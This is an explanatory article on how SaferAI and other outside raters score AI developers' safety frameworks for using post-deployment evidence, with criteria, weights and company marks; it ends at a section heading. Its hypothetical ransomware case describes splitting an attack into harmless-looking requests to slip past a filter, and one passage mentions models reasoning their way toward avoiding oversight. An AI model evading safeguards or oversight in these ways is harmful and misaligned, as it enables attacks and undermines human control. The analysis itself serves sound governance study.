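# How outside ratings judge whether AI developers use post-deployment evidence in their risk decisions

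## What does it mean to feed post-deployment evidence back into risk decisions, and who rates it?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include biological attacks prepared with a model's help and cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these documents for their own rules.

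Much of the evidence behind a risk framework comes from tests that a company runs before it releases a model. Evidence that these tests cannot supply, such as misuse cases, incidents and safeguard failures, emerges after release. A company feeds this post-deployment evidence back into its risk decisions when it uses the evidence to revise its understanding of a risk, the threshold at which it has promised to act, a safeguard, or a decision about who may use the model. Hardly anyone outside the company can observe this process, but several outside organisations score companies on it, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

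### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

In most frameworks, the company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place before it goes further. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include capability thresholds, and all twelve include safeguards on deployment.

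OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have misuse safeguards ready before it releases the model to the public. A model counts as Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

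The rule was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level. The trigger was testing before release, so the episode shows OpenAI acting on a threshold but not feeding post-deployment evidence back into its risk decisions. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

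Companies differ in how firmly they bind themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a table that pairs thresholds with safeguards, but since February 2026 Anthropic has presented the full set as a recommendation for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It does commit to a narrower list of its own plans and a public Risk Report every three to six months. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and an April 2026 update to Google DeepMind (2025) added another kind, Tracked Capability Levels.

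The terms that recur in discussions of these policies come largely from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which borrowed them from older industries. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm. One for cybercrime might begin with a gang using a language model to look for software flaws and end with malware running inside a large company. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, usually a test result, such as a model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions.

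A threshold is the level of an indicator at which a framework requires a stated response. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench must protect it at a specified security level, because that level keeps the yearly chance of about $500 million in damage below 1%.

In that example, the risk model links the risk the company will tolerate, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, so any two of them determine the third. Evidence from real use can matter a great deal because it can show that the risk model is wrong. If users do more harm with a model that scores 60% than the risk model assumed, the same score now means more risk, and the company has to strengthen the safeguard, lower the KRI threshold or admit that it tolerates more risk than it said. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods can barely support such numerical links,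 and most companies describe their thresholds more loosely in words, but the three quantities still depend on each other in those cases.

### Why testing before release is not enough

A test measures what testers could get a model to do in the time they had, but users have more time and there are more of them. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a way to work through long tasks, keeps improving after the model itself has stopped changing.

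New methods can also create a different route to harm, which is worse than misjudging the risk of a known one. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that accept very long inputs. A biology risk model might assume that the danger comes from what the AI model learned during training. But if users can paste in a stack of technical papers, a model that learned little about the subject can still help them, and an assessment based on the old assumption misses the danger.

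Attackers also read about safeguards and work around them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that safeguards may do worse in use than in tests, and that new forms of attack can require new safeguards even when the model's abilities stay the same. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard on known chemical and biological weapons but declines to guarantee it, citing "continually adaptive attackers".

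A company should rely on such evidence only up to a point. Aviation became safe partly by studying crashes, but Stelling and colleagues note that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave nobody the chance to learn from the first one. OpenAI similarly argues that safeguards against harms that have never occurred must be in place before there is any experience of them. The incidents a company can learn from are mostly smaller, such as a failed attempt or a jailbreak with little consequence, and somebody has to work out what they imply about larger ones.

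### The loop in five steps

Risk management standards treat monitoring, review and record-keeping as work that accompanies every stage of the process. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, left those activities out of their survey to keep it manageable. For post-deployment evidence, the work comes down to five steps:

1. Detect a case. A monitor flags an account, a researcher reports a jailbreak, or a victim complains.
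2. Interpret it. Analysts establish what happened and what it implies about the model, the safeguards or the attackers.
3. Pass it to whoever owns the risk assessment, the person with authority over that risk and responsibility for it.
4. Revise the risk model, the threshold, the safeguard or the deployment decision, or decide for stated reasons to leave them alone.
5. Record the change and the evidence for it.

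In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an AI model in March. In its risk model for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the developer assumes that the AI can help with single tasks but that a skilled human must combine them into an attack. The AI scored 48% on a hacking benchmark, below the threshold of 60%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards, mainly a filter that stopped 95% of harmful requests in testing.

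In June an automated monitor flags a customer who is probing hundreds of company networks. An analyst reads the logs and sees that the customer knows very little about hacking. A free program that appeared in May does the hard part by cutting an attack into dozens of harmless-looking requests, sending them to the AI one by one and assembling the answers. The analyst repeats the tests with the program attached. The filter now stops 20% of harmful requests, and the benchmark score rises to 64%. The analyst concludes that the safeguard is weak against this method, that the AI is over the threshold when people use it this way, and that the risk model is wrong to assume an attack needs a skilled human.

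The analyst sends all this to the manager who is responsible for the cyber risk assessment. The manager rewrites the ransomware risk model and orders that future benchmark runs include programs of the same type. Engineers build a monitor that looks at whole accounts instead of single messages. Until it works, only vetted customers may connect the AI to a network. The manager then records the change in the risk register, the company's running list of risks and the measures against them. The entry includes the date, the evidence, the old and new estimates, and the name of the person who approved the change. A shorter version goes into the next public report.

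Suppose instead that the same company never uses the case to update its risk assessment. The monitor flags the customer on the same day, a moderator closes the account within the hour, and the company describes the case in its next public bulletin on misuse. The detection is excellent, but the moderator's job is to close accounts, and nobody is responsible for asking what the case implies for the risk assessment. The manager who owns that assessment sees a line in a quarterly summary saying that 400 accounts were banned. The figure for the AI in the assessment stays at 48%, and in September the staff assessing the next model copy the sentence about the skilled human into the new document.

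Post-deployment evidence can fail to reach leadership even when no one hides anything or breaks a rule. Ordinary incentives can also keep it from getting there. Campos and colleagues warn that managers who benefit from passing good news upward can filter out bad news at each level, until leadership sees a small fraction of what it needs.

A company can also respond to post-deployment evidence by revising only a safeguard. Anthropic's (2026) public log of policy versions includes plans from October 2024 to use newly discovered jailbreaks to retrain the filters rapidly. In the invented case, this would train the filter to recognise the free program but leave the threshold and the risk model unchanged. That may be enough for a crude jailbreak, but it is too little for a program that replaces the skilled human, and the company can tell which it faces only through the interpretation step.

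The same log contains an example of a recorded change, and it shows that such a change need not make a policy stricter. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval set by its policy. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This evidence concerned the company's own procedure, not misuse, but an outsider can read what happened, what the company changed and why, and can disagree with the decision.

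### A promise, a process or a result

Someone rating a company on this loop could be measuring any of three things, and it is easy to confuse a score for one with a score for another.

Written promises are the simplest to check. OpenAI, for example, promises to verify any reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, and then to review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This covers interpretation and the start of revision, but sets no deadline. Anthropic promises to look back, in its Risk Reports, at certain decisions to use models internally and to discuss whether they still seem reasonable given what has emerged since. Anyone can compare such promises across companies, but writing them takes little effort.

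Whether a process works depends on what staff do in practice, including whether analysts have someone to send cases to, whether cases reach that person, and whether that person has the authority to change anything. Judging this requires internal records or conversations with the people involved.

A result is a threshold, safeguard or decision that changed because of the evidence, and ultimately a reduction in harm. Outsiders can sometimes see the change, but its cause is harder to identify, since a company may tighten a filter because of a misuse case, a laboratory test or a lawyer's advice. A lack of change is even harder to interpret, because the company may not have looked at the evidence, or may have looked carefully and rightly changed nothing.

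A company's promises, its practice and the quality of that practice do not always match. Stelling and colleagues, who score promises, report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document of test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. A company can also do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find unforeseen dangers) in research from 2022, but a rater cannot tell from such a paper whether the work continued. Even a process that runs on time may be a poor one, for instance if the company has set its threshold too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues write that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

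### Who does the rating

The best-known scores are document-based ratings, in which raters use published material, and sometimes a survey of the companies, but do not inspect internal records. Inside-access reviews, in which reviewers have access to records, systems or staff, are much rarer.

SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, and Campos and Stelling both did their studies there. For its latest ratings, its researchers read only the published frameworks and marked them against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

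The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. The Index covers much more than frameworks, including safety research and model cards. One earlier edition had 33 indicators in six domains.

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard and blog that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman set up. It too covers a broad range of safety practices and examines individual policies closely. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, for example, goes through OpenAI's thresholds and the response each one triggers.

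## How does SaferAI score monitoring and feedback?

SaferAI checks each company's framework against 65 criteria, a few of which concern evidence that arrives after release. Every criterion has a weight and a short checklist of what the framework should contain. In the latest ratings, Stelling and colleagues applied the criteria to twelve frameworks and combined the marks into one percentage per company, the highest of which was 34%.

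The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who divide risk management into four components. SaferAI turned each component into a dimension worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which risks the company considers, how it looks for new ones and whether it builds risk models.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and the indicators and thresholds that follow from that.
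- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and how the company monitors both the model and the safeguards.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who challenges and audits the decisions, and what the company discloses.

Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark, so a company can lead its peers and still get a low mark.

SaferAI does not score monitoring as a separate dimension. Campos and colleagues drew on Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk management standards, in which control and monitoring is one of five steps. They moved it into risk treatment, reasoning that safeguards and monitoring both serve to keep risk at an acceptable level. SaferAI kept this structure and gave monitoring half of the risk treatment score, or 12.5% of the total, compared with the 20% it would have received if the five steps were weighted equally.

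### Why SaferAI reads only the frameworks

For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI read everything the companies had published, including research papers and system cards (reports on a particular model's tests and safeguards), and graded each company out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post explaining that system, counted a grade above 4 as strong risk management and found that every company was far from that level. By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to the 65 criteria and the percentage scale, and it reviewed only the frameworks, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported.

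Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the scope. A framework commits a company to something it will keep doing, whereas a research paper or system card may record something it did only once. Companies publish very different amounts, so a rating that counts everything favours large companies. System cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that raters struggle to score them consistently.

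These are good reasons if the aim is to compare promises. But the narrower scope tends to miss post-deployment evidence, because companies tend to describe misuse cases and safeguard failures in other documents. A company could publish a monthly account of how misuse had changed its safeguards and get no marks for it unless its framework promised such changes. A company could also get marks for a well-written promise that it had not yet needed to act on.

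### From wording to a mark

Raters give a framework one of seven marks on each criterion. It gets 0% if it does not mention the criterion, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it treats it partially, with sparse details. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75%. A comprehensive treatment that deals with unusual cases gets 90%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks separating no mention from a passing mention matters more than making fine distinctions in the middle.

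SaferAI scores firm wording, such as "we will", higher than discretionary wording, such as "we may consider", because one purpose of a framework is to fix the company's practice in advance so that staff, regulators and the public can examine it. For some criteria, SaferAI also accepts outside checks in place of the company's own evidence. For example, if a framework scores higher on its provisions for outsiders to verify its security measures than on its own account of those measures, SaferAI uses the higher score. The criteria on novel risks after release have no such alternative.

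SaferAI scores discovering risks separately from using the findings, and it applies the same division to what companies learn after release. For example, Amazon wrote in its framework that its red-teamers "are critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". SaferAI gave this passage 10% under the criterion on discovering unknown risks, because Amazon seemed aware that red-teaming can reveal new things but did not commit to a process for finding them. The same passage earned 0% under the criterion on feeding red-team findings into risk models, because Amazon did not mention doing this.

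### The criteria that bear on the loop

Four of SaferAI's criteria directly concern post-deployment evidence. The number of each criterion shows its place in the hierarchy, so 3.2.4.2 belongs to the third dimension, risk treatment.

Criterion 2.2.1.3 covers changes in risk outside the company. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers watch external KRIs, such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime, as well as their own test results. In its checklist, SaferAI adds the population that uses the model to these indicators and specifies that they should trigger suitable safeguards. Evidence of known kinds of misuse could therefore affect a company's decisions. But that evidence need not come from the company's own users, so a developer could probably satisfy much of the criterion by following public reports on cybercrime.

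Criterion 3.2.2.1 covers whether safeguards still work. For full marks, a framework must describe systematic and continuous monitoring that would reveal when a safeguard falls below its KCI threshold. It must also justify the company's confidence that it would notice such a drop, and analyse how the monitoring itself could fail. A company that only promises to retest its filters from time to time meets only a small part of this standard.

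Under criterion 3.2.4.1, a company needs a structured process for finding novel risks after deployment, and reasons to think the process would find them. A novel risk can be a new domain of risk or a new way for harm to occur in a familiar domain such as cybercrime.

Criterion 3.2.4.2 comes closest to covering whether developers use post-deployment evidence in their risk decisions. It requires further risk modelling and scenario analysis when a company discovers a novel risk after release. One discovery may require changes to several risk models. SaferAI's example is evidence of instrumental reasoning, in which an AI model works out intermediate goals that would help it reach its final one. An AI model that reasons this way might try to avoid oversight in many settings, so the company would probably have to revise most of its risk models.

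This criterion goes a little further than its source, in which Campos and colleagues place the duty to update risk models in the training phase, after red-teamers have examined the new model. SaferAI extends that duty to risks that emerge once the model is in use. It also insists that developers model newly discovered risks. In its comments on Anthropic, it recommends a process for doing so "rather than only adjusting thresholds and safeguards".

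Two governance criteria indirectly support monitoring and feedback. Under 4.1.4, a framework should describe in detail what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information. Campos and colleagues described a broader process for escalating decisions rapidly whenever the level of risk changes, which would include a slow rise in misuse that nobody would call an incident. Under 4.2.5, a framework should set out what risk information reaches senior management and the board, in what form and how often.

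### What the criteria weigh

A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weight of every level above it. For example, criterion 3.2.4.2 makes up half of the marks for novel risks, which make up a tenth of monitoring. Monitoring makes up half of risk treatment, which makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore counts for 0.625% of the total score.

| Criterion | Subject | Calculation | Share of total |
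|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.1.3 | Risk changes in the outside world | 10% × 30% × 65% × 25% | 0.49% |
| 3.2.2.1 | Whether safeguards still work | 40% × 40% × 50% × 25% | 2% |
| 3.2.4.1 | Finding novel risks after deployment | 50% × 10% × 50% × 25% | 0.625% |
| 3.2.4.2 | Feeding novel risks into risk models | 50% × 10% × 50% × 25% | 0.625% |
| 4.1.4 | Incident escalation | 25% × 25% × 25% | 1.56% |
| 4.2.5 | Risk reporting | 16.7% × 20% × 25% | 0.83% |

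A company that went from 0% to 100% on 3.2.4.2 would therefore add about 0.6 points to its overall score. SaferAI publishes overall scores as whole percentages, so the change might not show. A more realistic improvement, from 10% to 50%, would add a quarter of a point. The two criteria on novel risks together make up 1.25% of the overall score, and all four direct criteria make up about 3.7%. A strong "tone from the top", meaning language that clearly commits the company to managing its risks, counts for up to 0.83%, which is more than a working method of updating risk models can add.

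There is a case for these weights. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer should do most of its risk management before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and staff who decide on safeguards well before release face less commercial pressure to cut corners. Feedback also depends on other parts of a framework, such as risk models, which account for 10% of SaferAI's total score. A company that has never built a risk model has nothing to update when a new risk appears.

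Campos and colleagues also suggest that developers track real incidents using logs from the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Developers could then set some thresholds specifically for deployment, in case the risk modelling was too optimistic. For example, a certain number of real cyber incidents would require new safeguards. Criterion 2.2.1.3, which counts for 0.49% of the total, covers part of this proposal, but no criterion is devoted to it.

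An overall SaferAI score contains almost no information about feedback. Two companies could differ by ten points overall without differing on any of the four criteria that directly address it. Readers interested in feedback need to look up the marks on those criteria.

### The criteria against the five steps

Even the individual marks cover the five steps of the loop (detect, interpret, pass on, revise, record) unevenly.

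SaferAI's criteria cover detection best, with direct criteria that together address failing safeguards, novel risks and changes outside the company. They cover interpretation less thoroughly. Under 3.2.4.2, a novel risk should lead to scenario analysis, but no checklist includes a method for working out what an ordinary misuse case implies, or staff assigned to do this.

SaferAI has two criteria that apply to passing the case on, one on risk reporting and one on whether every important risk has an owner. A framework could score well on both even if the team that bans accounts has no way to report the case to the owner of the cyber risk. Companies have scored 75% on risk reporting largely because of reports on capability tests and planned safeguards, which they can write before a model has any users.

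The difference between novel and known risks matters most when a company revises its risk models. In the earlier ransomware example, a free program replaced the skilled human, which created a new route to harm in a familiar domain. If a company had made a promise that earned full marks on 3.2.4.2, keeping it would mean revising its risk model.

Now suppose the developer assumed that ten criminal groups a year would try to use its AI for ransomware, but finds forty in its logs. They use the method it expected, and the filter stops the same share of their requests as before. If each group is as likely to succeed as the developer assumed, the expected damage is four times as high, and a capability threshold based on the old estimate is too lenient. Criteria 3.2.4.1 and 3.2.4.2 do not apply because the risk is not novel, and 3.2.2.1 does not apply because the filter works as well as before. Criterion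 2.2.1.3 might apply if the framework treats the number of attempts as an indicator, but the required response would be a stronger safeguard. A developer could therefore get full marks on all four criteria without using data on known misuse to recalibrate a threshold.

The system has a strong requirement for cases where safeguards fail. Under 2.2.4, worth 3.25% of the total, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot show that a safeguard meets its KCI threshold, and it should explain how it would withdraw a model already in use. These are the most drastic steps that post-deployment evidence could lead to. However, the requirement relies on the company having set the thresholds correctly.

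No checklist includes a log of which thresholds changed, when, and on what evidence. Stelling and colleagues recommend such logs in their discussion but do not score them. The closest items they score are a system for tracking risk levels over time and, as one possible sign of a good risk culture, continuous updates to the framework.

The criteria also set no deadline for reassessing a risk once new evidence arrives. SaferAI rewards companies for repeating their capability tests at fixed intervals, such as every six months, and after a set increase in the computing power used for training. Repeating the tests on a schedule eventually catches improvements in the tools people use with a model. But the schedule doesn't depend on what monitoring finds, so a company that tested in May could wait until November to consider a case found in June and still comply with its framework.

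### How much depends on the rater

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement despite the checklists. Reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether an ambiguous passage should count as "partially addressed" (25%) or "moderately addressed" (50%). On 3.2.2.1, that difference changes the overall score by half a point, nearly as much as going from the lowest to the highest score on 3.2.4.2.

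One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team repeated this process until few disagreements remained. When a company changed its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores. These reviews should catch mistakes and uneven treatment, but they are a weaker check than having two people score the same framework independently, because a reviewer who starts from an existing score may be inclined to accept it.

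Scores on the same criteria can change considerably from one rating to the next. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 score sheet, uses SaferAI's numbering and weights for this dimension. It gives OpenAI 50% for covering the known risks and 10% for justifying the ones it leaves out. The later ratings by Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 75% and 50% on the same two criteria. OpenAI's framework was apparently the same both times, since it was published in April 2025 and Stelling and colleagues list only xAI and Google DeepMind as having rewritten theirs during the analysis.

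Those two changes alone added 3.25 points to OpenAI's overall score, about five times the most any company could gain on 3.2.4.2. Other marks fell, and OpenAI's total for risk identification rose only from 27% to 32%. Meta's fell from 33% to 23%. SaferAI had also merged some criteria in the meantime, so different readings of the same words may not explain all of the movement. Still, small differences between companies or between editions are weak evidence that the companies differ or have changed.

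SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third out of the twelve.

SaferAI deals with the problem of judgement mainly by publishing how it reached its scores. For every company and criterion, it gives the score, the passages it relied on, its reasons and usually a suggestion for improvement. Together these run to more than 100,000 words. A reader who thinks a passage deserves 50% instead of 25% can change the score and recalculate the total. Readers who care mainly about feedback can also ignore SaferAI's weights and compare companies on the four direct criteria alone.

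## Which companies score well on feedback, and what happened when frameworks were rewritten?

Meta scores highest on the four criteria that directly concern post-deployment evidence, well ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the highest overall scores. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Meta 21%, with a median of 18% across the twelve companies. For monitoring novel risks after release (criteria 3.2.4.1 and 3.2.4.2 combined), they give Meta 63%; Cohere and G42 25% each; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 10% each; and Anthropic 5%.

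The last column of the table is a simple average of the four criteria, included as a rough comparison of the companies. SaferAI does not publish this average.

| Company | Overall score | Risk changes in the outside world (2.2.1.3) | Whether safeguards still work (3.2.2.1) | Finding novel risks (3.2.4.1) | Feeding novel risks into risk models (3.2.4.2) | Simple average of the four (not a SaferAI figure) |
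|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 21.3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 21.3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
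| Naver | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 48 marks, 33 are 10% or lower and only one is above 50%. Criterion 3.2.4.2 requires a company to promise to respond to particular discoveries, and a promise to review its framework every year doesn't meet that requirement. Marks can therefore be low even though METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements of these policies.

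Meta's lead over Anthropic on the four criteria is worth only about 0.8 points of the total score, whereas Anthropic's lead in governance (49% against 15%) is worth 8.5 points. Even SaferAI's monitoring subtotal, where Anthropic scores highest with 51% and Meta gets 24%, is misleading about feedback because it also covers capability testing. Anthropic earned 100% there for specifying how often it repeats its tests.

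The marks apply to particular versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect in May 2025. They also scored OpenAI's framework of April 2025, xAI's of August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. Meta presented its framework in February 2025. Anthropic has since issued five more versions and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, so their marks do not apply to their current promises.

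### Why Meta comes first

Meta plans periodic exercises and workshops in which experts look for new threat scenarios. SaferAI gave this plan 50% on its criterion for finding novel risks. The score was not higher because Meta does not specify the format or frequency of the exercises, or explain why they would find new threats.

Meta scored 75% for feeding novel risks into risk models because it says it is open to adding "entirely new risk domains" to its assessment and commits to designing new tests for the scenarios that the experts identify. Meta also had more risk modelling to update than most companies. Its 41% for risk modelling was the highest score of any company, partly because it publishes a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent.

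However, experts in a workshop can think up new threats without looking at any misuse cases. Another passage refers more clearly to real use. Meta writes that observing models in the settings where people use them helps it judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and adds, "We will update our Framework based on these observations." This is the plainest promise of feedback that Stelling and colleagues quote from the frameworks they scored, and it earned 50% under the criterion on whether safeguards still work.

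SaferAI's main reservation is that Meta sets a very high trigger for its process, which starts only if a model would make it possible to carry out an entire threat scenario. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, in which the model would have to break in, gain higher privileges, move between machines, find the valuable data and take it out. If a criminal group used a model for most of these steps and hired a specialist for the one the model couldn't do, the group could do a great deal of damage, but Meta could reasonably conclude that the model had not enabled the whole scenario.

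This matters more for post-deployment evidence than for testing. Testers can set up the full scenario and see how far a model gets, but evidence from real use consists mostly of partial successes and failed attempts. A company that waits for a complete success before acting would ignore most of what it could learn before a disaster.

Meta also says little about who would act on the evidence. It scored 10% for naming risk owners, 10% for its incident procedures and 25% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, while Anthropic scored 50%, 50% and 75%. Anthropic had described how bad news could reach the people in charge but had not promised to look for novel risks after release, whereas Meta had promised to look for them and make revisions but had barely described how the news would travel. At either company, an analyst's case could fail to reach someone with authority over the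 risk assessment.

### Equal marks for different promises

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored 50% on whether safeguards still work, but they had promised different things. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied a stricter set of protections, the ASL-3 standard, to its more dangerous models. For these models, Anthropic had to state in advance what evidence would show that a system was "operating within the accepted risk range" and how it would review the system's performance at reasonable intervals. An outsider who saw that statement could later compare it with what happened.

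Google DeepMind wrote that it may update its safeguards, and its arguments for why a model is safe, "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It could keep this promise without changing anything, whatever the monitoring found. OpenAI's promise to follow up on evidence of failing safeguards is firmer. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote for this criterion, Meta is the only one of the four companies that promised to change the framework itself. These passages are more informative about feedback than the companies' identical marks.

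Google DeepMind's second place depends on one mark that has little to do with misuse. It scored 50% for monitoring how risks change in the outside world, while no other company scored more than 25%. SaferAI gave this mark because Google DeepMind uses "model independent information" to assess risk, including its own progress in speeding up machine-learning research. This information is useful for assessing one risk, but a company can collect it without examining how customers use its models. Without this criterion, Google DeepMind's average would fall from 30% to 23%, level with OpenAI and slightly behind Cohere and G42, while Meta's would rise to 58%.

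Cohere's 50% for finding novel risks is also doubtful. It got the mark for describing "continuous monitoring" as a way to identify risks, but its process mostly concerns security vulnerabilities. Stelling and colleagues write that no company apart from Meta commits to scanning for novel risks after release or to incorporating them into risk models, but their own table gives Cohere the same mark as Meta for scanning and gives G42 partial credit for both activities. Their statement fits Cohere's wording better than the mark does, since looking for vulnerabilities in a company's own security will rarely reveal a new way for customers to cause harm. Even if the 50% is right, Cohere's process covers only detection, because it scored zero for incorporating novel risks into risk models.

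The text and table also disagree elsewhere. In its summary of Meta's strengths, SaferAI calls Meta the only company to monitor risk levels beyond its models' capabilities, but Google DeepMind's mark for this in the table is twice as high. In its summary of Google DeepMind's strengths, SaferAI praises three governance councils that the company no longer names. Perhaps SaferAI rescored the criteria after Google DeepMind rewrote its framework but did not update all of the text. The marks and quoted passages are a better guide than the summaries where they disagree.

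xAI got 10% for finding novel risks. It mentions watching how people use its models as a way to identify risks, but apparently means only the kinds of risk that its framework already names. This is a pity, because xAI has one of the better starting points. It describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published example in any framework. Evidence from real use could show that one of those steps had become easier, but xAI got 0% for a way to feed such findings back.

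G42's marks need more caution than the others because SaferAI helped write its framework. Its 25% for feeding novel risks into risk models is the second-highest mark on that criterion. The conflict of interest cannot explain Meta's lead, and leaving G42 out would not change the order of the other eleven companies, but the conflict could affect G42's own rank. If a stricter rater gave G42 10% on each of the two criteria for novel risks, its average would fall from 21.3% to 13.8%, below those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

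### What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI took out

Google DeepMind once had a more specific promise about post-deployment evidence. In version 2.0 of its framework, it listed what its monitoring should draw on:

- cases of misuse and attempted misuse
- results of tests that continued after the safeguards were in place
- statistics about its own intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes
- updated threat modelling

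In version 3.0 it replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring".

The statistics on escalation (passing a case to someone more senior) could have shown whether misuse cases reached people who could act on them. Few companies promise to measure escalation, and none of SaferAI's criteria calls for it.

Google DeepMind also changed its policy on updating its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under version 2.0, it would update the safety case through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. Under version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated" if monitoring makes this seem necessary. The new wording connects monitoring to the safety case more directly, but Google DeepMind now decides whether an update is necessary and, because of the word "may", whether to make one.

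Stelling and colleagues lowered the mark for monitoring safeguards because of these two changes. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework got 50%. The next mark on SaferAI's scale is 75%, so version 2.0 presumably got at least that, which is more than any company now has on this criterion. The drop lowered Google DeepMind's overall score by about half a point. SaferAI's published total was 20% both in July 2025, before the rewrite, and afterwards, so the total doesn't show the change.

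Two other edits to Google DeepMind's framework affect feedback less directly. Version 2.0 named three councils that could be involved in decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who should receive the evidence. The first version set a fixed interval for repeating capability tests, which the company later replaced with "regular" evaluations.

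OpenAI removed a promise to look for new kinds of risk. In its early framework, labelled beta, it described a dedicated workstream for finding and adding "new or nascent categories of risk" and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The April 2025 framework sets conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it, for instance that the harm is plausible, severe and measurable. These conditions help staff decide what to do with a risk that someone has already noticed, but they don't make anyone responsible for finding new ones. A new form of misuse may also be hard to measure because it is new. OpenAI scored 0% for looking for unknown risks before release and 10% for doing so afterwards.

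xAI had the worst result in SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, as Chow (2024) reported. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and replaced it in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version, it drops the commitment to outside testing and says that it "may notify" law enforcement. These edits lowered its marks for outside verification and escalation, among others. They did not affect the four direct criteria, on which xAI now has only one mark above zero.

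xAI's thresholds are a more serious matter. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version does not. In July, between the two, xAI released Grok 4, and Stelling and colleagues note that its results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. If xAI removed the thresholds because of those results, the evidence did change the framework, but in a way that spared the company from having to respond. xAI may also have had other reasons, such as finding that the tests were poor indicators of danger. It published no explanation that would let outsiders tell the difference.

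### Weaker practice or shorter text?

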